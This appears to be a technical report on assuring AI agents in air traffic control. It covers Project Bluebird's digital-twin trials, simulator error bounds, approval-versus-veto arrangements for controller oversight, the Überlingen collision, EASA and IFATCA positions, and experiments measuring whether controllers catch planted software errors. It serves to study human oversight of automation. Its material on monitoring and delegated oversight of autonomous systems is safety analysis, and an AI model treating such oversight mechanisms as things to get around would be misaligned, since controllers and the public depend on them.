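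The exams also exposed a problem that fast-time tests might have missed. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, published by CANSO, the trade association for air navigation service providers, NATS researcher Richard Cannon says the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up in real time. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and failed. Cannon attributes this to processing power, not the agent's method, but a controller would have to work with the limited agent.

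Neither Hawk nor Falcon is a machine-learned component, so their grades are weak evidence of how a learned agent would do. Pepper and colleagues mention five mature agents, including some that use reinforcement learning, but give exam results only for Hawk and Falcon.

### Bluebird's plan for shadow running

In *Aerospace America*, Karp and Iannotta described the next step, a trial planned for 2026. An agent would receive live data from the London centre and control digital copies of the aircraft, and researchers would compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty. The data would flow only one way, so nothing in the experiment could reach the operations room. Because the copies respond to the agent, the trial would avoid the main weakness of ordinary shadow running. However, after the first few instructions, the agent would mostly be controlling simulated flights.

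In preparatory trials with recorded traffic, an agent controlled the London Middle sector while human controllers handled the airspace above it. The Turing Institute called the results promising. The controllers pointed out unrealistic features of the simulation, such as a sector with the wrong shape.

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) lists checks that live data will need. The system should raise a warning if the data arrive late or the traffic falls outside the twin's intended domain. Researchers should also compare the live stream with the archived record of the same period. Wind is a particular concern because the archive contains estimates made with later observations, whereas a live trial has only forecasts.

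No result from the live trial has appeared. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026), published in March, reports two awards for the project but no new test results. In autumn 2025, NATS used a platform built on the twin to assess applicants for controller training (NATS, 2026). Project Bluebird has also released an open-source version of the twin, *BluebirdATC*, and is running a competition for agents.

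Limited operation would follow shadow running. A Bluebird case study, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, describes a hypothetical trial in one sector in which a learned agent recommends instructions and a controller decides whether to give them. A dedicated safety officer watches, and the system records every recommendation and response. According to the case study, no earlier trial shows what the criteria for starting or stopping should be.

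### How simulator errors limit the evidence

All of Bluebird's results so far depend on how closely the twin matches reality. For the exams, researchers compared it with the training college's simulator. Instructors suggested that an aircraft could be up to 2.5 miles or 500 feet out of place without altering the conflicts in an exercise. Between 92% and 100% of aircraft stayed within these limits, depending on the exam, and researchers checked the rest by hand. The limits are generous, since errors of 2.5 miles in each of two aircraft could add up to the entire 5-mile minimum separation. The average errors were far smaller, at about a quarter of a mile or less and under 40 feet.

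Real traffic is harder to reproduce. Pepper and colleagues tested the twin's single best predictions on a week of flights. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the average error in descent rate was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for the standard EUROCONTROL model. That is a large improvement, but an error of that size would exceed the 1,000-foot vertical separation minimum if it lasted two minutes.

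An agent's safety test depends less on predicting each flight than on getting the range of possible flights right, so the researchers also compared how long simulated and real 737-800s took to finish their descent. The share of aircraft that had finished by any given time differed by at most about 16 percentage points between the two groups. No regulator has yet said how much difference is acceptable. Agreement on typical descent times would also not show that the digital twin produces unusually fast or slow descents often enough.

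Other errors come from what the twin leaves out. Keane and colleagues note that it cannot yet represent holding patterns or instructions that take effect later, and that it treats "this speed or greater" as an exact speed. Radio failures and other emergencies must be set up manually. Keane and colleagues do not yet claim to have assured the twin for its intended use. If developers both train and test an agent in the twin, the agent may come to depend on the twin's simplifications, and the test will not reveal this.

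Other research systems simplify more. In *Automating the Resolution of Flight Conflicts*, Vouros, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2022) connected a learned system to Spain's operational platform, but assumed that every aircraft changes level at 17 feet per second. Updates arrived every 30 seconds, and an airliner at 480 knots covers 4 nautical miles in that time. In *Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning*, Ribeiro (2023) acknowledges that the results depend to some degree on the settings of the simulated airspace, and that the methods still need testing with bad weather and less certain aircraft positions.

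More simulation cannot correct these errors. At 50 times real speed, a thousand computers could simulate 30 million hours of one sector in 25 days. If no failure occurred, the failure rate *in the simulator* would probably be below 1 in 10 million per hour. But suppose real traffic produces a dangerous situation that the simulator cannot represent at a rate of *u* per hour, and the agent fails every time. The bound on the real failure rate is then

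3/*n* + *u*.

If *u* is 1 in 100,000, the total stays above 1 in 100,000 however many hours the computers run.

Only real traffic can show how large *u* is. Bluebird's archive of 20 million flights could help. At perhaps half an hour per flight, it would hold 10 million flight hours. Researchers could search these records for situations that the twin cannot reproduce. They would find some immediately, because the twin cannot reproduce holding patterns.

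## Dividing decisions between the controller and the machine

Project Bluebird's agents control a simulated sector on their own. In a real operations room, a provider will usually keep a controller in charge and rely on that person to catch the software's errors. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The controller has to know what the software is about to do, be able to stop it, and have time for both.

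### Who proposes, who decides and who acts

Suppose two jets are flying towards each other at the same level, and a planning tool calculates that one of them should descend 1,000 feet to avoid a conflict. The provider could require approval before action, so that the tool shows its proposal and nothing happens until the controller accepts it. It could give the controller a veto within a time limit, so that the tool sends the instruction when a countdown ends unless the controller refuses. Or it could have the controller supervise automatic action, so that the tool sends the instruction immediately and the controller can only correct it with another one.

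Requiring a controller's approval differs most from giving the controller a veto when the controller is too busy to respond. If the machine needs approval, it doesn't send its instruction, and two jets on course for a collision stay on course. If the controller only has a veto, the machine sends the instruction whether it is right or wrong.

The display has to show more than the proposed instruction, because a controller who sees only "descend to 35,000 feet" cannot tell whether the tool has accounted for a third aircraft at that level. Controllers also need to be able to refuse a proposal quickly, and the tool has to update its plan when they do. If the controller turns the aircraft instead, the tool must plan around the turn, or its next proposals will be based on a descent that never happened.

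### The time budget

Two minutes before they would collide, the jets are 32 nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots. They lose the 5-mile minimum after about 101 seconds. To stay legally separated, one must be 1,000 feet lower by then, and the descent takes much of that time.

Several of the times in the table come from the official report on the Überlingen collision, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU.

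| Step | Seconds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the jets are 5 miles apart | 101 | Calculated |
| Controller gives the instruction | −8 | One call at Überlingen took just under 8 seconds |
| Pilots begin to respond | −5 | Training standard for collision avoidance instructions |
| Jet reaches a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute | −12 | The Boeing 757 at Überlingen |
| Jet completes the 1,000 feet | −34 | Calculated, with a steady build-up to that rate |
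| Left for noticing, understanding and deciding | 42 | |

The 5-second figure may be too low, because pilots answering a controller first have to understand the call. If the controller is talking to another aircraft when the alert appears, that call alone may use up 8 of the 42 seconds. How long controllers take to notice and understand a conflict depends on the display and the traffic, so a provider has to measure it with its own staff and equipment.

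Earlier detection helps more than faster reactions. If the tool detects the conflict four minutes before the collision instead of two, the controller has 162 seconds instead of 42.

Distance alone is a poor guide to urgency. An aircraft flying at 140 knots covers 3 miles in about 77 seconds. If a vehicle drives onto the runway when the aircraft is that far away, subtracting the time for the call and the pilots' response leaves the controller at most 64 seconds. Two aircraft 3 miles apart on the same approach, with the follower 20 knots faster, would take nine minutes to meet. The two jets would close the same distance in 11 seconds.

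### Comparing approval, veto and supervision

Let *T* be the number of seconds until separation is lost, and *m* the time that controllers need, in nearly all cases, to notice, understand and decide. Giving the instruction and completing the descent take 59 seconds. Approval works only if *m* is no more than *T* − 59. A veto limit *v* has to meet two conditions at once:

*m* ≤ *v* ≤ *T* − 59.

For the two jets, *v* cannot exceed 42 seconds. If controllers need 50 seconds, no allowable limit gives them enough time, and the provider would have to detect conflicts earlier or let the software act alone.

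The next table assumes a veto limit of 20 seconds and an instruction that takes equally long whoever sends it.

| Arrangement | If the controller does nothing | Time to stop a wrong instruction | Time to spare once the jets are 1,000 feet apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The jets lose separation | Unlimited, since nothing is sent | Depends on the controller |
| Veto within 20 seconds | The tool sends the instruction after 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |
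| Supervision | The tool sends the instruction at once | None | 42 seconds |

Supervision leaves the most time to spare when the software is right, but if the software is wrong, a correction can come too late. Suppose another aircraft is flying 1,000 feet below the jets, and the controller notices 30 seconds after the tool starts sending its instruction. The correction takes another 13 seconds to give and follow. By then the jet has descended about 600 feet and is still descending, only 400 feet above the other aircraft.

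Simple probabilities seem to favour the veto over approval. Suppose controllers fail to respond in time to 1 prompt in 20, and 1 proposal in 100 is wrong. Approval then leaves 1 conflict in 20 unresolved. With a veto, a wrong instruction goes out unopposed in only 1 conflict in 2,000 if the two kinds of failure are independent. They may not be, because a crowded sector can both cause software errors and distract the controller.

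False conflicts further weaken the case for a veto. If the tool reports ten false conflicts for every real one, controllers will fail to veto about one unnecessary instruction for every two real conflicts, and each of those instructions moves an aircraft that was already safe. If controllers must approve each instruction instead, missing a prompt about a false conflict does no harm. A veto therefore suits a tool that reports few false conflicts, while approval is better for one that reports many, as long as it detects conflicts early.

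### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, one controller in Zurich was handling all of the centre's airspace. A second had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years. The controller on duty was working at two adjacent workstations on different radio frequencies, because a delayed Airbus was approaching Friedrichshafen while two other aircraft crossed at about 36,000 feet. These were a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots.

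Technicians were modifying the centre's systems and had put the radar into a fallback mode, which removed the visual short-term conflict alert. According to BFU, the controller did not know the alert was missing, and the system did not indicate it. The direct telephone lines were also off. When a conflict alert warned a controller in Karlsruhe, across the border, staff there tried eleven times to phone Zurich and could not get through.

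| Time (UTC) | Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | 128 | The conflict alert appears in Karlsruhe |
| 21:34:42 | 50 | The onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The Zurich controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | The Tupolev begins to descend; TCAS tells it to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:00 | 32 | An audible conflict alert sounds in Zurich, but nobody notices it |
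| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

The fallback mode had raised the minimum separation from 5 miles to 7, and the aircraft came closer than 7 miles at 21:34:56. Given the 59 seconds in the time budget, the controller needed to start speaking by about 21:33:57 to prevent this. The Karlsruhe alert appeared 33 seconds before that deadline, so a working visual alert in Zurich with similar settings might have been early enough.

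On the Tupolev, a pilot with no duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The aircraft's operations manual described the controller's instructions as one of the most important protections against collision, yet the operator's rules also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS instructions. International rules left considerable room for pilots' own judgement. BFU found the rules incomplete and partly contradictory, and listed this among the causes.

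The controller could not see the instructions TCAS had given either crew, because no automatic link sent them to the ground. After repeating the instruction to descend to the Tupolev's crew, the controller turned back to the Airbus. BFU assumes that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend. The controller's late intervention thus defeated TCAS, which had given the two aircraft compatible instructions.

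The BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller says, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. It also called for an automatic link to the ground, a clear indication when the conflict alert is unavailable, and an audible alert that continues until the controller acknowledges it.

A planning tool that sends its own instructions could create the same kind of contradiction. For example, its countdown might end and an instruction go out while the controller is telling the same jet to climb. To guard against this, the tool could cancel the countdown as soon as the controller starts giving either aircraft an instruction. The provider would also need a rule for which instruction pilots follow if they receive both.

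### EASA's objectives for explanation, override and error

European rules set detailed human factors requirements for the design of large aircraft cockpits but, according to EASA's 2024 concept paper, have no equivalent for air traffic control equipment. A provider's safety assessment must cover the people affected by a change but need not examine how well the equipment suits them. The concept paper proposes objectives to fill this gap for AI systems. EASA considers existing interface guidance sufficient for a Level 1A display, and the new requirements for explanations start at Level 1B.

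An explanation is relevant if the controller can use it to judge whether a decision is appropriate. It might include the system's goal, the factors it weighed and the source of its data. For the two jets, "descend, clear of traffic below, wind data 20 minutes old" would be more useful than a list of the model's weights. EASA recognises that a long explanation takes time to read and may be useless in an emergency. Controllers should therefore be able to ask for more detail, and the explanation for an urgent decision may come afterwards. Until then, controllers have to rely on what they learned about the system in training.

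A Level 2A system must give feedback early enough for the user to check or veto any decision. Where procedures require a second person to confirm a decision, the system must ask the user for that confirmation and act on a refusal. EASA asks for "timely" information but doesn't specify a number of seconds, so the provider has to work one out from a time budget like the one above.

Some of the objectives have the machine check the controller instead. In urgent situations, a collaborative system should detect the user's poor decisions, warn of them and suggest better ones. This could have helped in Zurich, but it also gives the controller one more alert to assess when time is shortest. If the software is wrong, the controller may abandon a good decision.

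EASA expects AI to change the errors people make. A controller may accept a plausible but wrong proposal, or leave out a task because they believe the system is doing it. Frequent approvals also create more chances to press the wrong button. The system should make such errors less likely, tolerate those that still occur and help the controller detect them. For example, it could repeat an instruction back before sending it, or state clearly which tasks currently belong to the controller.

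When the system fails, EASA wants it to diagnose the problem, tell the user what has stopped working, and propose a way to continue. In Zurich, a message that the visual alert was off would have met part of this objective. It is harder to handle a learned component that leaves a real conflict off its list, because the component has no sign that anything is wrong. Detecting the omission requires an independent check. EASA suggests monitoring the output and switching to a traditional backup system, and letting the user turn the function off if wrong outputs become a distraction.

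### Level 3, where nobody may be present

All of these objectives assume that someone is monitoring the system, which may not be true at Level 3. EASA's 2024 paper gave fully autonomous control of a sector as an example of the most advanced level, at which no user remains to receive an explanation. EASA's June 2026 revision of the concept paper covers Level 3, and the consultation on it closed on 12 August 2026.

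*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes a proposal that includes two forms of oversight for such systems. With remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. With delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" does the monitoring. Both are meant to satisfy the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI.

Remote oversight is hard to fit into the time available. A controller who has been watching the sector already knows most of the traffic when an alert appears, whereas a remote supervisor has to learn it from scratch. If that takes longer than 42 seconds, the supervisor cannot act in time in the example of the two jets, however good the controls. Remote oversight is more realistic if the system can recognise trouble many minutes ahead or keep the aircraft safely apart until the supervisor is ready.

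Delegated oversight avoids the delay, but the overseer, like a safety net, must not fail for the same reasons as the system it monitors. A simple program that checks the distances between aircraft could detect a loss of separation, but it could do little to check whether the system's plan for the next ten minutes was sensible.

EASA's 2026 paper leaves open who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, and suggests that authorities put the question to applicants.

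### Who should have the final say

The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) accepts AI only as decision support that does not replace the controller's decision. Its policy, reproduced in IFATCA's *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), also requires that controllers responsible for decisions always be able to manage their airspace safely if the tools fail.

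The second condition may be more restrictive than the first. Suppose a controller can safely handle 12 aircraft alone and 18 with a tool. If the tool can fail without warning, the condition limits the sector to 12, so the tool adds no capacity. A provider that wants 18 has to show that the controller can get back to 12 in time if the tool fails, perhaps because a simpler backup keeps the aircraft apart while neighbouring sectors stop sending more.

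IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026) criticises designs in which software takes the routine work and hands back the rare, difficult cases, because controllers then lose practice in the skills those cases demand. The working group wants controllers to remain active in planning and monitoring, and would accept extra workload from a new tool only if it tangibly improved safety. IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group (JCHMS)* (2025) calls for everyone involved in a design to discuss whether the AI or the controller is in control.

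Pilots' organisations take a similar position. The European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations have published a joint paper on AI. *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (de Vos, 2026) presents that paper as a defence of human control over safety decisions. Slides from a legal forum at ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, sum up the US position as "Technology can inform; it cannot decide."

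That summary is stricter than current practice. TCAS already decides which aircraft climbs and which descends, and pilots must follow it even when the controller's instructions conflict. Aviation has therefore accepted automatic decisions where people have too little time and the task is narrow enough to test thoroughly, but most of a controller's work meets neither condition.

The main arguments for going further are capacity and flexibility. In the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*, people and automation share responsibility for safety and efficiency. Controllers could serve larger areas because they would qualify based on how well they operate the system instead of how well they know particular sectors. A provider could then move staff to where traffic was heaviest. IFATCA's 2025 paper on liability itself cites a forecast that passenger numbers will double by 2037, and accepts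 that handling such growth safely requires more sophisticated systems.

However, a controller who does not know a sector well may find it harder to take over when the system fails. The roadmap's gain in flexibility makes IFATCA's condition about tool failure harder to meet. Whether the flexibility matters more than this difficulty depends on how often the tools fail and how much warning they give, and providers can measure both.

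Automation might also improve safety by preventing mistakes that tired or overloaded people make. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA's proposed revision accounts for this through a "net safety benefit". A system shown to make operations safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless its failure could be catastrophic.

### Responsibility

Requiring a controller to approve an action before the machine takes it does not make responsibility clear if the controller has only five seconds and no independent information, because the approval is then close to a formality. IFATCA argues that controllers cannot reasonably be held fully accountable for errors from opaque automation that they did not help design. Its policy is that their responsibility should decrease as automation increases and their ability to intervene declines.

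This principle is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with the demand that AI should never replace the controller's decision. If controllers always make the final decision, courts and employers have a simple reason to blame them for the result. IFATCA's liability paper discusses the alternative of shifting liability towards manufacturers and providers, which would make the legal question whether the product was defective instead of whether the controller was negligent. Until the question of liability is settled, IFATCA wants controllers to be free not to use an AI tool. That would protect individual controllers, but a sector where some use the tool and others refuse it would need a safety assessment for both ways of working.

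The question of liability remains largely unresolved. IFATCA's *The future of Air Traffic Management* calls it perhaps the "biggest elephant in the room" and describes EASA's 2025 proposal on AI trustworthiness as a first approach to it. In the meantime, a provider can at least write down who decides for each function and how long that person has.

EASA's 2024 paper asks for recordings that let investigators reconstruct the system's inputs and outputs and its interaction with the user. These should show when the system's proposal appeared, what the controller could see, and when the controller responded. After the Überlingen collision, BFU recommended recording background speech and sounds at controllers' workstations, as is already done in cockpits. If a controller approved a wrong instruction, such a recording could show whether they were checking the traffic at the time or talking to another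 aircraft.

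## Measuring whether controllers catch the machine's errors

A provider that relies on controllers to catch software errors has to find out how often they do. Researchers usually study this in simulators, where they can make the software fail on purpose.

### Conflicts that the software misses

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers with software that pointed out conflicts. The simulation used Free Flight, a concept in which pilots share responsibility for separation. When the software was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was inaccurate, they detected one particular conflict better without it. One conflict is not enough to estimate a general miss rate, but the result shows that a tool can help when it is reliable and still make its own errors harder to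 catch.

One explanation is loss of awareness. A controller who has not been following the traffic closely has to work out what is happening before taking over. General Aviation News (2009) reports that Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic simulator with four levels of automation. After the automation failed, those who had used more automation were worse at detecting collisions.

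More recent experiments complicate these findings. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) gave 192 participants one of four versions of a simulated conflict-detection task. Some participants had software that highlighted possible conflicts for them to resolve, some had software that resolved conflicts itself, and some had both. The automation failed only once. The table compares how many people missed the failure, using the group that had only the resolving software as the baseline.

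| Software provided | What failed | Share who missed the failure, compared with resolving software alone |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

When the highlighting worked, it also helped people notice 23.6 seconds sooner that the resolving software had failed. But when the highlighting failed, many people missed the conflict, apparently because they had come to rely on the highlights to tell them where to look. If the four groups were equal in size, the 42-point difference is about 20 people and the 8-point difference is about four.

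The planning tool in the earlier examples works much like the highlighting, since it lists conflicts and leaves the controller to resolve them, so its low AI Level does not mean that controllers will easily notice a missing conflict. In Sethumadhavan's experiment, by contrast, people who had worked with less automation were better at detecting collisions after the automation failed. These results are too mixed to predict how a new tool will affect its users, so a provider has to test its own design.

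### Acting on wrong advice

Software can also mislead people by giving bad advice. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish two forms of over-reliance. Complacency is checking the software too little, and automation bias is letting its advice distort or replace one's own judgement.

In earlier experiments, participants supervised a simulated life-support system with the help of software that diagnosed faults. When the diagnosis was wrong, 21% of participants acted on it in one experiment and 75% in another. Most of those who acted on it had not checked it properly. People who had never seen the software fail were especially likely to skip the checks, which is a good reason to include failures in controllers' training.

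More checking does not prevent every error. Experiments by Manzey and colleagues suggest that some people see contradictory information and dismiss it, while others look at it without taking it in. Reminding controllers to check the radar would therefore do little for either group.

It is also unclear whether software that does more of the work causes more bias. Manzey and colleagues gave engineering students one of three aids. The first only diagnosed faults, the second also recommended actions, and the third carried out the actions once the student confirmed them. Over-reliance was similar with all three. But when Sarter and Schroeder tested pilots with software for handling ice on the aircraft, wrong information did more harm if the software also recommended what to do.

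### False alerts and under-reliance

Under-reliance means ignoring or overriding software that is right. Many people expect false alerts to cause it. Sanchez Hernandez, Ayo and Panagiotakopoulos surveyed 34 aviation experts in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI) Framework for Improving Trust* and found that false alerts and missed events greatly reduce trust, which then takes time to rebuild.

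Evidence from real operations is more reassuring. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar tracks around 495 conflict alerts at US en route centres. They found that 45% of the alerts were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. A conference version of the study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), adds that controllers often acted before the alert appeared.

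These controllers were evidently finding conflicts themselves and using the alerts as a backup. The result may not apply to a tool that controllers use as their main way of finding conflicts, or to one with many more false alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 short-term conflict alerts at a West African centre to be false, which would give a controller little reason to treat the next alert as real.

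Estimates also depend on what counts as a bad alert. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of en route conflict alerts in the US were nuisances. An alert can be a nuisance without being false, for example if the controller is already resolving the conflict. A lack of response therefore does not prove that the controller ignored the alert.

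Designers can reduce false alarms by making a system less sensitive, but it will then miss more real events. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports a more general experiment in which people did better with a system that produced four false alarms for every miss. It concludes that some extra false alarms are worth accepting because misses are so harmful.

### Why most alerts about rare events are wrong

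Four false alarms per miss is a hard ratio to achieve when the event is rare. Suppose 3 in 1,000 approaches end in a go-around, and a model predicts 80% of these but also gives a false alarm on 2% of normal landings. Out of 10,000 approaches, it predicts 24 of the 30 go-arounds and gives about 199 false alarms on the 9,970 landings. Only 24 of its 223 alerts are right, or about 1 in 9, and it gives about 33 false alarms for each of the 6 go-arounds it misses.

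In general, if *p* is the share of approaches that end in a go-around, *h* the share of go-arounds that the model predicts, and *f* the share of normal landings that cause a false alarm, then

share of alerts that are right = *ph* / [*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

The table keeps *p* at 0.3% and *h* at 80%.

| False alarm rate | False alarms per 10,000 approaches | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
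| 2% | 199 | 11% |
| 0.24% | 24 | 50% |
| 0.027% | 3 | 90% |

At an airport with 600 landings a day, the 2% model would give tower controllers about 13 alerts a day, 12 of them false, even though a supplier could truthfully describe it as 98% accurate. A provider should therefore ask what share of the alerts will be right at its own airport. That share depends on the local go-around rate, so a model that works well at one airport can produce mostly false alerts at another with fewer go-arounds.

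### Predicting go-arounds at Munich

SafeOPS, a SESAR project, studied how tower controllers would use predictions that an arriving aircraft will go around. These predictions matter most when an airport uses one runway for both landings and departures. If an arriving aircraft goes around just after another has taken off, the two may fly close together along similar routes.

*Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2023) describes a model developed with data on 227,044 approaches to Munich, of which 646 ended in a go-around. The researchers also ran simulations with five controllers between June and August 2022, in which one aircraft was ready to depart while another approached in cloud. They decided in advance whether an alert would appear and whether it would be right.

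| Distance from runway (nautical miles) | Go-arounds predicted | Alerts that are right | Effect of a correct alert | Effect of a false alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8% | 91% | Aircraft stay apart; departure loses its slot | Arrival lands; departure loses its slot |
| 4 | 21% | 87% | Aircraft stay apart | Unnecessary go-around |
| 2 | 34% | 88% | None | None |

Without a prediction, the two aircraft lost separation, coming within 1.93 miles of each other while only about 160 feet apart vertically. With a correct alert at 4 miles, they stayed at least 3,470 feet apart vertically whenever they were within 3 miles, and the controller took four actions instead of six. An alert at 2 miles came too late to help, because the departing aircraft already had its take-off clearance.

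The model avoids the base-rate problem by giving very few alerts, so it misses most go-arounds. The published percentages are consistent with a test set with 129 go-arounds, in which the model gave only 11 alerts at 6 miles, ten of them correct. With so few alerts, the true share of correct alerts could be as low as about 64%.

The false alert at 4 miles led the controllers to hold the departing aircraft, which was already on the runway. This blocked the runway, so they had to send the arriving aircraft around even though it would otherwise have landed normally. In operational records, the false alert would look like a correct prediction, so a provider that used those records to count correct alerts would overestimate the model's accuracy.

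The exercise shows what controllers can do with a prediction but not how reliably they would do it. *Impact Evaluation of the Developed Decision Support Concept* (Beller, Kurth and colleagues, 2022) reports that all five controllers agreed on the tactics and recommends involving more controllers in future. The project's poster, *Risk Framework for AI-based predictions*, rates excessive confidence in the predictions as highly unlikely. That rating is an estimate, and there is reason to test it because 21% and 75% of people acted on a wrong diagnosis in the life-support experiments.

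*Subset Simulation Based Operational Risk Assessment of Procedures for Go-Around Handling* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2024) used computer simulation to assess the tactics because so few runs with controllers were possible. Simulation can cover many more combinations of aircraft and timing, but it cannot show how often a real controller would overlook an alert.

### Advice in the controller's own style

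Another SESAR project, MAHALO, studied whether controllers accept advice more readily when it resembles their own solutions or comes with an explanation. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report usable data from 32 of the 34 controllers they recruited in Italy and Sweden. The controllers first resolved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. Weeks later, they received advice based on their own solutions, the group's solutions, or an algorithm that aimed for an optimal solution. Each type of advice had three versions, with explanations ranging from a line showing the new heading to a diagram with text. Every controller saw all nine combinations in two traffic situations.

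| Simulation | Angle between the aircraft's paths | Advice that controllers agreed with most |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 68° | Optimal |
| Italy | 134° | No clear overall preference |
| Sweden | 68° | Personal and optimal |
| Sweden | 134° | Personal and group |

The researchers conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, but this table only partly supports that. Personal style was also hard to define, because most controllers did not resolve the same conflict the same way each time. The researchers had too little data to train a model for each controller, so they built the personal advice from patterns in each controller's solutions.

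The distance that the advice would leave between the aircraft explains the results better. The optimal advice aimed for about 7 miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden. Controllers tended to respond better to the advice when this distance was close to what they normally left.

Fuller explanations did not increase acceptance overall and, if anything, reduced it. They made the intended distance clear, so controllers could see when it differed from their own preference. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the project's summary on the EU research portal, argues that a good explanation should lower acceptance of poor advice. It also notes that advice can add work, because controllers have to compare it with their own plan.

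MAHALO did not test whether controllers catch dangerous advice, because none of its three advice styles was designed to be unsafe. A controller who accepts everything will also accept the errors, so a high acceptance rate is not evidence of good oversight. Personalised advice might make errors harder to catch if controllers trust a familiar-looking solution and check it less. A provider considering personalised advice should plant unsafe advice in each style and compare how often controllers reject it.

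### Malfunctions planted for professional controllers

In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (2026), Borghini, Latrach and colleagues planted errors in the automation. Twenty professional controllers in Toulouse handled dense simulated traffic for three eight-minute periods, first with extensive automation, then with basic tools, and finally with the extensive automation malfunctioning. In the last period, the software sometimes marked a conflict as being handled when it was not. The researchers recorded brain activity and found that controllers performed better when signals linked to attention, stress, workload, vigilance and effort were more closely connected. They excluded three controllers because of faulty data.

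The performance measure makes this result hard to use for safety. It divides an expert's rating of the controller by the controller's own rating, then divides that ratio by the time the controller takes to answer a pop-up question. If two controllers answer equally fast, one rated 2 out of 5 by the expert and 1 by themselves scores twice as high as one rated 5 by both. A controller may also score lower because they were busy correcting a conflict and answered late. A provider needs to know whether controllers found the false "handled" marks and how long it took them.

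### Designing an oversight test

An oversight test measures how well controllers detect and correct the errors that a particular tool is likely to make. The errors planted in the test should resemble failures that developers found during verification and simulation. For the planning tool, they might include the following:

| Planted error | Correct response | Problem the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
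| A real conflict is missing from the list | Find it on the radar display and resolve it | Over-reliance on the list |
| The tool suggests descending towards a third aircraft | Reject the suggestion and find another solution | Acting on wrong advice |
| The list stops updating | Notice, report it and work without the list | Loss of awareness |
| The list shows several false conflicts, then a real one | Resolve the real one | Under-reliance |

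The test should also contain long stretches when the tool works correctly. These make the errors less predictable and show how often controllers override good advice. Without them, a controller who rejected every suggestion would get a perfect score.

Recordings should show when each error appeared, when the controller noticed it and when the aircraft were safe again. The moment of noticing is hard to observe directly, but eye-tracking, the controller's actions and an interview afterwards can help. The same evidence can help show whether the controller never looked at the relevant aircraft or looked and misunderstood. These two failures need different remedies. A correction that comes too late should count as a miss. An average correction time of 30 seconds is not reassuring if one controller in ten exceeds the time budget.

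Participants should be working controllers who have had the training that staff will receive before the tool enters service. Each planted conflict should also appear in sessions without the tool, as in Metzger and Parasuraman's comparison, to show whether the tool makes detection better or worse. The order of sessions with and without the tool should vary between controllers so that practice does not favour one condition. MAHALO's researchers rotated their traffic patterns so that controllers would not recognise a situation they had already seen.

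SafeTeam's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025), which includes the UK Civil Aviation Authority's view of a proposed en route assistant, calls for further work on formal monitoring of how controllers interact with such tools. It suggests a workload questionnaire and lists safety indicators such as the number of controller interventions. These measures are useful alongside planted errors but cannot replace them, because fewer interventions could mean either that the tool is better or that controllers have stopped checking it.

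### Setting the pass mark

The provider should set the pass mark before the test and base it on the safety case. If the safety case depends on controllers missing no more than 1 in 100 hidden conflicts, the test results have to support that figure. The table shows how much a test can establish when each controller faces one unexpected error.

| Controllers tested | Errors missed | Upper 95% bound on the miss rate |
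|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 45% |
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 20 | 1 | 22% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

Most of the experiments with controllers described above were far too small to support a claim that controllers miss only 1 error in 100, even if nobody had missed anything. A provider could instead claim a miss rate of 1 in 10, which requires testing 29 controllers with no misses, and compensate by requiring the software to hide fewer conflicts.

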